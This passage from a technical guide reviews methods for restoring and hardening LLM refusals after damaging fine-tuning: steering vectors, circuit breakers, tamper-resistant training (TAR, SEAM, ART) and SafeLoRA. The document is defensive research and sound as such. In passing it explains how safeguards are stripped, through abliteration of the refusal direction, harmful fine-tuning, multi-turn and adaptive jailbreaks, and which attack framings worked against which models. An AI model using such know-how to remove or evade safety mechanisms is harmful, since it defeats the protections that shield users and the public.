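If the contractor's model came from a well-known base model, the company might hope to reuse a vector that someone else had extracted. Du, Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They took refusal directions from Meta's finished chat model, from its base model and from a related model that had received only SFT on a different organisation's data, then applied all three to the chat model. They used 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

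| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 0% | 98% |
| The chat model itself | 100% | 1% |
| The SFT relative | 98% | 36% |
| The base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction was nearly useless, although the two models share an architecture and most of their training. The SFT relative's direction worked almost perfectly for causing refusals but much less well for preventing them. This fits the findings of Joad and colleagues, since many vectors can cause refusal, but preventing it requires removing the ones the model uses.

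Not every feature changes this much in training. Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false statements worked about equally well whether it came from the base or the chat model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning kept 74% of their benefit when moved from the base model to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. A vector from Qwen's mathematics model made the Qwen chat model worse. If the company knows a model's parent, it can therefore identify vectors that might transfer, but it still has to test them. For refusal, it is usually easier to extract a new vector, which takes a few hundred prompts and no training.

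### One base model, three ways to learn refusal

Du and colleagues compared models that differed in both data and training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried to isolate the effect of the method. They used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, producing nine models. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe (with the reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o), and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization).

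Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed the method to correct a weakness of SFT. They found that training a small model only on preferred responses also made the rejected responses more probable, since nothing in the SFT loss discourages them. ORPO adds a penalty that compares the two. It first averages the log-probabilities of a response's $m$ tokens and converts the result to odds:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

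For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the penalty before weighting by $\lambda$ is 0.22. If the two responses were equally probable, the penalty would be 0.69. Unlike DPO, ORPO does not need a second copy of the model for comparison.

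The data that Nguyen and colleagues describe as matched is only partly matched. The two SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so its models trained on 11,179 prompts drawn by matching those 4,000 to the original BeaverTails data. Differences between ORPO and the SFT versions could therefore come partly from the data, which makes the comparison between plain and reasoning SFT cleaner.

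| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
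| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Training also moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three families, and the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the reasoning SFT direction. In Qwen, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages, relative to the typical size of the activations at each layer, peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO but rose gradually through the network after reasoning SFT.

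Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning examples create a different kind of refusal mechanism. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The Gemma and Qwen models with reasoning training write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may arrive at a refusal later in the text than the other models do.

To find out which layers actually affect refusal, the team used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt through the model but replaced the activations at one layer with those from a harmless prompt. If $L$ is the model's preference for a refusing word over a complying one, the layer's effect is

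$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

A value of 1 means changing this layer alone makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means no effect. The effects peaked in late layers in every model. The team then patched individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33), while the largest after reasoning SFT came from an MLP block that supported refusal (+0.90). MLP blocks dominated in Qwen under all three methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly across components, and their ranking changed considerably when the team resampled the prompts.

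The paper links these patterns to the attacks that worked on each model. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were weak against role-play and similar framings, whereas Qwen was weaker against requests in disguised spelling, such as text without vowels. But disguised requests already succeeded more than 70% of the time against Qwen's base model, so the weakness probably predates the refusal training. These results are preliminary because each type of attack was tested with only 60 prompts. They suggest that provenance could be useful, since testers who know the base model could use it to choose which attacks to try first.

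### What steering cost

The team measured capability with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering Llama towards refusal quickly ruined its scores:

| Steering strength | Llama SFT | Llama reasoning SFT | Llama ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The ORPO model scored barely above that before any steering. Lost knowledge alone cannot explain a score of zero, because a model that had forgotten everything could still guess. The steered models must have stopped giving usable answers.

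Gemma's accuracy barely changed even at strength 20. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast to overlap between safety and general ability in Llama's activations, but a difference in the scale of the two models' activations could explain much of it. Joad and colleagues found that the lowest strength that reliably produced refusals was 2.5 for Llama-3-8B and 100 for Gemma-2-9B. Their models and set-ups are not identical to those of Nguyen and colleagues, but by this measure strength 10 is four times what Llama needs and a tenth of what Gemma needs. A fairer test would set the strength relative to the size of each model's activations, or compare accuracy at the strengths that produce the same rise in refusals.

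For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers compared two sets of five layers. The "recognition" layers had the largest relative gap between harmful and harmless averages, and the "execution" layers had the largest effect when patched. The names come from *Knowing without Acting*, but they are best read as labels for two ways of choosing layers, because a large gap does not by itself show that a layer recognises harm. In Qwen's reasoning model the two sets were the same.

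| Model and layers steered | Attack success, strength 0 → 20 | MMLU accuracy, strength 0 → 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma SFT, recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma SFT, execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma reasoning SFT, recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma reasoning SFT, execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen SFT, recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
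| Qwen SFT, execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen ORPO, recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen ORPO, execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |
| Qwen reasoning SFT | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

Recognition layers are the better place to steer in Gemma, most clearly after reasoning SFT. In Qwen after ORPO, steering the execution layers reduced attacks at least as much and barely lowered accuracy. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that recognition layers are consistently better.

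For Qwen after SFT, the results depend on the steering strength. Steering the recognition layers at strength 20 gave the lowest attack success in the table, but accuracy fell close to guessing. Some of the apparent safety may come from broken answers, which a judge looking for harmful content would probably rate as safe. At strength 10, attack success was 15.6% and accuracy was 59.5%, a better result than steering the execution layers gave at any strength tested.

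These are single runs on 250 attack prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The tests of steering towards refusal also measured only attack success and accuracy. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests rise along with refusals of harmful ones, and MMLU scores would not show that increase.

Steering away from refusal gave some of the more practical results. At strength −20, it cut the Gemma ORPO model's refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen's SFT model, the same strength cut these refusals from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%.

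### Editing one component, and the claimed trilemma

Changing a single attention head would be more precise than steering whole layers. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on three heads, one each in Llama SFT, Gemma SFT and Gemma ORPO. In Gemma SFT, attack success stayed at around 36%. In Gemma ORPO, steering away from refusal should have reduced refusals of harmless prompts, but the refusal rate rose from 30.8% to 33.2%, a change of six prompts out of 250.

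The Llama model repeated the word "I" endlessly at strength 20. It also failed at strength 0, where it repeated the question. Adding zero times a vector should leave a model unchanged, so the fault must be in the intervention code. The Llama run therefore did not test whether editing that head could work.

The paper derives a trilemma from these findings. It identifies three desirable properties: refusal is spread over many components, so that an attacker cannot disable it by finding a few; steering towards safety preserves the model's abilities; and safety behaviour can be corrected with small, local edits. It reports that no training method it studied provides all three.

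This is a fair description of the nine models, since none of them demonstrated all three properties, but the evidence doesn't show that the properties conflict. The team edited single heads in only three models, none of them trained on reasoning or from the Qwen family, and did not try editing the MLP blocks that dominated in several models. They also apply the criteria unevenly. They define preserving ability as keeping MMLU accuracy steady under steering, which Gemma ORPO did, but they count ORPO as failing because the Gemma version refuses too many harmless prompts. By their own definition, Gemma ORPO meets two of the three criteria.

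The first and third properties are somewhat in tension by definition. If refusal depends on dozens of components, changing one of them should have little effect. But a correction can be small and still affect many components. Steering the Gemma ORPO model along a single direction across five layers reduced its excessive refusals by about a third with only minor side effects, and a developer might reasonably call that behavior correctable.

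### Using one recipe on several models

The same procedure can be used on different models, but the vector, layer and strength have to be fitted to each one. The results above give little support for copying these settings from one model to another, even among models from the same base. The token position also varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the activation at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

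For each new version from the contractor, the company should extract the vector again, try several layers and strengths on one set of prompts, and test the chosen setting on a different set. It should count successful attacks, refusals of ordinary requests and correct answers to unrelated questions, and read some of the output. It should also run the steering code at strength 0. If that changes the answers, as it did in Llama, the company should fix the code before relying on any other results.

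None of this requires the training record. The company can use the weights to find where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, and run the model to see whether it reasons before it answers. The record might shorten the search by suggesting where to start, but it could also mislead. For example, someone who had learned from Gemma to steer the recognition layers would choose poorly for Qwen after ORPO. None of these studies compared settings chosen using knowledge of the training with settings found by trial.

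A model that has lost its refusals is a harder case, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may still show what the requests are about without giving a vector that triggers refusal. When Du and colleagues steered the Llama base model with its own direction, it refused 59% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the chat model steered with its own. The company may then need to recover the lost direction from an earlier checkpoint, so it has to know which model the contractor started from.

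Steering also gives no more protection than a filter once somebody else has the weights. Even if the company stores the added vector in the model file as a constant term, whoever receives the file can extract the refusal direction with the same few hundred prompts and remove it.

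## Circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training

Circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training build protection into the model's weights, unlike filters. Circuit breakers defend against harmful prompts, and tamper-resistant training against people who alter the model itself.

### How a circuit breaker works

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but if a prompt gets past the refusal, nothing stops the model from completing the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed training that changes the activations a model computes while it produces harmful content, so that the answer breaks down, often into incoherent text.

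The training uses two sets of texts. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team had a model without safeguards write. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The team froze a copy of the original model, ran each text through both the copy and the model in training, and compared the activations. For a text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set, the loss is

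$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

and for a text $x_r$ from the retain set it is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ stands for the frozen copy's activations and $h_{\text{cb}}$ for those of the model in training. The first loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If the frozen copy computes $(3, 4)$ for a harmful text and the trained model computes $(4, 3)$, the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. At $(4, -3)$ the cosine is zero. Pushing on to $(-3, -4)$ would make the cosine −1, but the loss would still be zero, so training has no reason to go that far. The second loss is the ordinary distance between old and new activations, which keeps the model's handling of harmless text in place.

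Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change from the first step to the last step $T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the team used $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps. The weight on disrupting harmful text starts at 10, drops to 7.5 halfway through and ends at 5, while the weight on preserving harmless text rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Most of the disruption therefore happens in the first steps, and later steps increasingly repair any damage to ordinary use. The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

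The method targets harmful content because it varies less than the requests for it. People can disguise a request for nerve agent instructions in countless ways, but the prompts that succeed all produce similar instructions. Zou and colleagues argue that the model's representation of those instructions does not depend on the prompt. If so, the defender needs good examples of harmful answers but doesn't need any jailbreak prompts.

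In tests on Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking cut the average success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%, while scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. However, refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31. That four-point increase is large by Anthropic's standard, which allowed its filters to add at most half a percentage point to refusals on conversations from the same collection.

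### What it assumes about the model

The frozen copy is the model as the company received it, so the company can install a circuit breaker without an earlier checkpoint or any record of the contractor's data or objectives.

The recipe does depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. When a model with working refusals reads such a request, its activations may reflect the coming refusal more than the harmful content. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the circuit breaker set for these models and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to Llama's retain set, because training without them damaged the model's abilities. The company can check whether its model refuses by asking it a few harmful questions.

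Another model, Mistral-7B, complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests before the training and 4.9% afterwards. This is encouraging for a company whose model has lost its refusals, because the method evidently does not need strong existing refusals. It does need the model to represent harmful and harmless text differently.

Circuit breaking also depends heavily on the harmful examples used in training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes instead to recover safety features that training has weakened but not removed. Zou and colleagues' own results support the criticism. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities also protected against other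 harms better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. A company worried about financial fraud should therefore include examples of fraud in its circuit breaker training set.

Circuit breakers mainly require harmful examples, which could also be used to train a probe, with the answer stopped whenever the probe fires. Zou and colleagues tested this on Llama, setting the threshold to match the circuit breaker's 6.2% refusal rate. Across five test conditions, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe, 6.8% against a small neural network and 3.1% against the circuit breaker. The comparison favours the probes because the attackers did not know about them and so did not try to evade them. But a probe leaves the model unchanged and allows a clear refusal message instead of the garbled text a circuit breaker produces. The two can also be combined, since a tripped circuit breaker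 changes the activations so sharply that a probe should detect it easily.

### Results under stronger testing

Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the low failure rates came from single prompts. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attempts succeeded against the same circuit-breaker model. The team found that including the earlier conversation moved the model's activations for a harmful reply closer to those for harmless text. This undermines the assumption that the model represents harmful content the same way whatever came before it. The exact rate is uncertain because the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success, but the gap from 3.8% is too large for those disagreements to explain.

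In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences by studying each one and adapting their attacks to it. They defeated all 12, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit breakers failed on every request in the test.

The harmful examples used to train circuit breakers are plain requests and answers, so Nasr and colleagues are not quite right to class the method among defences that train against existing attacks. However, Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using a fixed set of known attacks, so the design was not wholly independent of those attacks. A fixed set of attacks can show that a defence fails, but it is weak evidence that the defence will hold. A company that installs a circuit breaker should have somebody try to defeat that installation over whole conversations.

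### TAR: rehearsing harmful fine-tuning

Those tests did not change the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can also tamper with the model by changing its weights or activations to remove its safeguards. Circuit breakers give little protection against tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) found that after harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time against a Llama model with circuit breakers and 72.5% of the time against the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

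Their alternative, tampering attack resistance (TAR), rehearses the tampering during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. The procedure then repeats a loop:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that a copy attacked in this way would end up safer.
4. In the same adjustment, train on ordinary text to preserve the model's general ability.

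The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights after the simulated fine-tuning and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe they are. An exact calculation for step 3 would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps. The team used a shortcut instead. They worked out which changes would make the attacked copy safer and applied those changes to the original.

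The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Training the model to maximize the attacker's training loss made that loss very high for the first few simulated steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually hindered the attacker at every simulated step. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

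TAR worked much better for restricting knowledge than for protecting refusals. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, an unprotected Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%, while the TAR version averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%. In the refusal version, attacks after tampering still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Protection also varied when the fine-tuning differed from the kinds the team had simulated.

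### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

TAR is designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which lets the fine-tuning proceed but makes the model lose its general abilities in the process.

The method relies on gradients. A loss function's gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary text roughly as follows:

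$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a^{\top} g_b$$

If the gradients are at right angles, the product $g_a^{\top} g_b$ is zero and the step does no damage. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the loss on ordinary text goes up. With $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, a step of 0.1 raises that loss by about 0.08, and the damage accumulates over hundreds of steps. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients:

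$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term moves the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The second trains it to refuse harmful requests, which also proved essential for preserving its general abilities. The third sets the trap. Minimising it exactly requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimated them by recalculating the gradients at slightly shifted weights. Even so, the third term roughly tripled the training time.

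In the team's tests, no attack left the model both harmful and capable. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, as could happen if a customer included harmful examples by accident, the trap did not ruin the model. General ability barely changed, and the harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for an unprotected model. Wang and colleagues say it is still unknown how well SEAM would work on very large models or against attackers who deliberately preserve the model's abilities while training it on harmful data.

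### Abliteration-resistant tuning

TAR and SEAM are meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested them against interventions that involve no fine-tuning, and attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The high end of that range uses the best result from up to 96 variants on each prompt, so a single altered model would usually have a lower success rate. The researchers attribute the result to both safeguards suppressing harmful answers without removing the knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

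They then proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to abliteration, the removal of the refusal direction from the weights. At each training step, the procedure computes the direction at every layer, tries removing each one, and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most probable. If $\tilde\theta$ is the edited model, $y^-$ a harmful answer, $y^+$ a refusal and $\text{CE}$ the usual loss on a text, the objective is

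$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} = -\gamma_1 \log \text{CE}(\tilde\theta;\, y^-) + \gamma_2\, \text{CE}(\theta;\, y^+)$$

The first term makes harmful answers unlikely from the edited model, and the second makes refusals likely from the original. As in TAR, the developer calculates changes on the edited model and applies them to the original.

ART helped against abliteration but not against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, while the rate for harmful fine-tuning stayed at about 77%. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for harmful fine-tuning. On a smaller model, ART also helped against an attack that does not change the weights. These are real improvements, but the attacks still succeed too often for the model to be safe to give to an attacker.

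### What the safeguards cost

| Method | What it prepares the model for | Measured cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Prompts that lead to harmful content | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% |
| TAR, knowledge version | Harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average |
| TAR, refusal version | Harmful fine-tuning | Conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 |
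| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning | Average benchmark score fell from 51.6% to 50.8% |
| ART | Removal of the refusal direction | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they show what kind of side effects to expect but do not rank the methods. SEAM appears to have almost no side effects in its developers' tests, but when Kuo and colleagues trained it on a newer Llama model with different data, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to 63%. Accuracy on the same test was 47.4% with TAR, but Kuo and colleagues simulated only 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning instead of the original 64, so their TAR results may not show the method at its best. The 11% for ART comes from a model with only a billion parameters. Adding ART to TAR on that model cut refusals of harmless requests from 13.5% to 5%, so the side effects of the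 two methods do not simply add up.

Independent testing has also lowered expectations of robustness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and found at least one highly effective kind for every model. The models included versions of Llama trained with circuit breakers, TAR and ReFAT, an earlier method that also simulates the loss of refusals during training. They counted only tampering that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so the tampered models were still useful to an attacker.

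### Past training and future tampering

A developer can apply TAR, SEAM or ART without any record of how the model was trained, so in that respect they are as method-agnostic as a circuit breaker. But each depends on a prediction of how somebody will later try to change the model.

Unlike a fact about past training, such as whether the company's contractor used RLVR, a prediction about tampering can become false because people know about it. An attacker who reads that a model resists fine-tuning will try something else. Developers can patch particular weaknesses, as Tamirisa and colleagues showed for TAR, but only the ones they have found.

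Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that a large model has so many weights that training can nearly always produce harmful behaviour in some way that a defence doesn't restrict. In one experiment, they kept the weights close to those of the safe model, but the share of harmful responses still rose from 8% to 73% while the distance between the two models' weights hardly changed.

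One defense is designed for providers that fine-tune models on customers' data. During fine-tuning, an extra loss keeps the model's final activations for a few dangerous questions close to those of the original safe model. This kept harmful responses at about 6% on average, compared with 71% without protection, and did not affect accuracy on the customers' tasks. But the provider has to run the training itself, because a customer who has the weights can leave out the extra loss.

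Accidental tampering is easier to predict. Customers who fine-tune a model for their own work are not trying to evade its safeguards, and the developer may know roughly what data they will use. Before release, the developer can fine-tune a copy on similar data and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Knowing a customer's plans therefore helps in much the same way as knowing provenance.

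### The case for raising the cost

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker can remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, concede that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tamirisa and colleagues similarly do not try to stop an attacker who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining, since that person could train a model without safeguards anyway.

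Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs. They still accept that imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards in the weights. The extra work needed to break a safeguard protects more when every attacker has to do it. When a company runs the model on its own servers, each attacker has to find a way through, and the company can watch for attempts and block accounts. With open weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguard and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Removing the safeguard therefore has to take enough work to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, which is much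 harder than deterring a typical user. Removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining may protect a model for longer, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge.

The company with the faulty model can choose its safeguards according to where the weights will go. If the model stays on its own servers, outsiders cannot alter the weights, so tamper-resistant training would make the model less capable for little benefit. The company would do better to add a circuit breaker as a second layer behind the filter. It should install the circuit breaker after all other fine-tuning and reinstall it whenever the contractor delivers a new version, because further training can undo it. If the company plans to give the weights to customers, it can add TAR or ART, but it should decide whether to release the weights on the assumption that someone will eventually remove the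 safeguards.

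## Projecting weight changes onto a safer subspace

TAR and SEAM only help if a developer applies them before somebody fine-tunes the model. The company's contractor has already fine-tuned the model, and the company wants to keep what it learned about customer questions while undoing the damage to its safety. Several methods try to do this by splitting the change in the weights into a part that fits the model's earlier safety training and a part that doesn't.

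The split relies on a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions. Projecting a change onto a subspace keeps the part that lies within it and drops the rest. These methods use projection to keep directions associated with safety training, whereas abliteration uses it to remove the refusal direction from the weights.

### SafeLoRA step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced the method that most later work builds on or compares itself with. SafeLoRA needs an aligned model, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and an unaligned version of the same model, usually the base model. It treats each weight matrix separately:

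1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned weights to get a difference $V$.
2. Use $V$ to build a projection matrix $\hat C$.
3. Project the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with $\hat C$.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projected version. If it falls below a threshold $\tau$, replace the update with the projected version.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

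and the last two are

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \hat C\,\Delta W \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat C\,\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The subscript $F$ means that the calculation treats each matrix as one long list of numbers.

Suppose the safe direction is $(1, 0)$ and the update is $(3, 4)$. The projection is $(3, 0)$. The update has length 5, the projection has length 3 and their inner product is 9, so the cosine between them is 9/15, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the update unchanged, while a threshold of 0.7 replaces it with $(3, 0)$.

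The method uses a threshold because projection can also remove what the model learned from fine-tuning. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise dialogues, a threshold of 0.35 replaced about 11% of the updates. For Llama-3-8B, they needed to replace about 35% of the updates.

If $V$ is square and invertible, the formula for $\hat C$ gives the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The matrices the team fine-tuned in Llama-2-7B are square, and a difference between two sets of trained weights will usually be invertible. Yet the team reports that this version did reduce harmfulness, so the computed matrix cannot have been the identity, possibly because of numerical error in the inverse.

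For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

The approximation takes about 0.009 seconds per matrix instead of 2.2, but it is not a true projection, because it also rescales the update. If the safe direction in the example were recorded as $(0.1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the approximation would turn $(3, 4)$ into $(0.3, 0)$ instead of $(3, 0)$, though the cosine would still be 0.6. SafeLoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the update.

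One of SafeLoRA's most striking results came from a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Applying SafeLoRA to every update lowered the attack success rate from 96% to 3% and returned the model's conversation score to 6.34 out of 10. The original chat model had the same attack success rate and a score of 6.31. Deleting the updates would have restored that original model, so this test does not show that SafeLoRA can separate harmful changes from useful ones.

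### Which checkpoints it requires

SafeLoRA needs no training data or further training, but it needs both parent checkpoints and an update the company can separate from the rest of the weights. This is easy if the contractor supplies a LoRA file and names the chat model it belongs to. If the contractor has merged the update into the weights, or fine-tuned all of them, the company must subtract the starting checkpoint, which it may first have to identify. Hsu and colleagues did this for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 and again reduced attack success from 95% to 3%.

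If a third party had removed the model's refusals before the contractor began, subtracting the contractor's starting point would miss that damage. The company should instead subtract the original developer's chat model, so that the update includes both the tampering and the contractor's work.

Some developers release a chat model but not its base. For these cases, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the chat model on a few harmful examples until it loses its safeguards, then use that copy as the unaligned model. In their test, this worked almost as well as using the official base model. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) still say in *SaLoRA* that SafeLoRA cannot work without the base model. The fine-tuned copy answers that objection in principle, but Hsu and colleagues tested it on an update trained only on harmful data, and deleting that update would also have worked.

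### Alternatives to SafeLoRA

CSULoRA (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, May 2026) also corrects an update after training and needs the same two checkpoints. It selects enough of the strongest input and output directions of $V$ to account for 95% of $V$'s energy (the sum of its squared entries). It then splits the update into four blocks, according to whether each part lies within the chosen input directions, the chosen output directions, both or neither.

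The block that lies within both stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

where $E_b$ is the block's energy. Suppose the block within both sets has energy 1 and the others have 1, 2 and 6. The denominator is 1.5, so the method multiplies the other blocks by 0.60, 0.43 and 0.20. The largest block outside the preferred directions shrinks most, but none disappears. A final step compresses the result into a LoRA file of the original size.

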